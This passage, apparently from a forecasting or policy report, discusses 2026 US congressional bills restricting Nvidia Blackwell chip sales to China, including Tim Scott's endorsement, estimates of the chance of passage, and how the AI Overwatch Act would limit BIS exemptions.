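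Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first supported the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to the plan and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Congress was expected to release the combined text within days.

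McGuire thinks Congress will probably pass all three bills by the end of the year. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, was more cautious and gave up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of them pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The final wording will matter as much as the vote, because the versions so far differ on whether the department starts with a study or a requirement.

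The AI Overwatch Act, one of the companion bills, could affect Question 2 more directly. It would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Unless the final text makes an exception for chips with built-in limits, BIS could not exempt a network-limited Blackwell chip during the ban, however secure it was. BIS could still offer an exemption for older chips such as the H200, but Faisal reports that Nvidia has already stopped selling those under licence in China.
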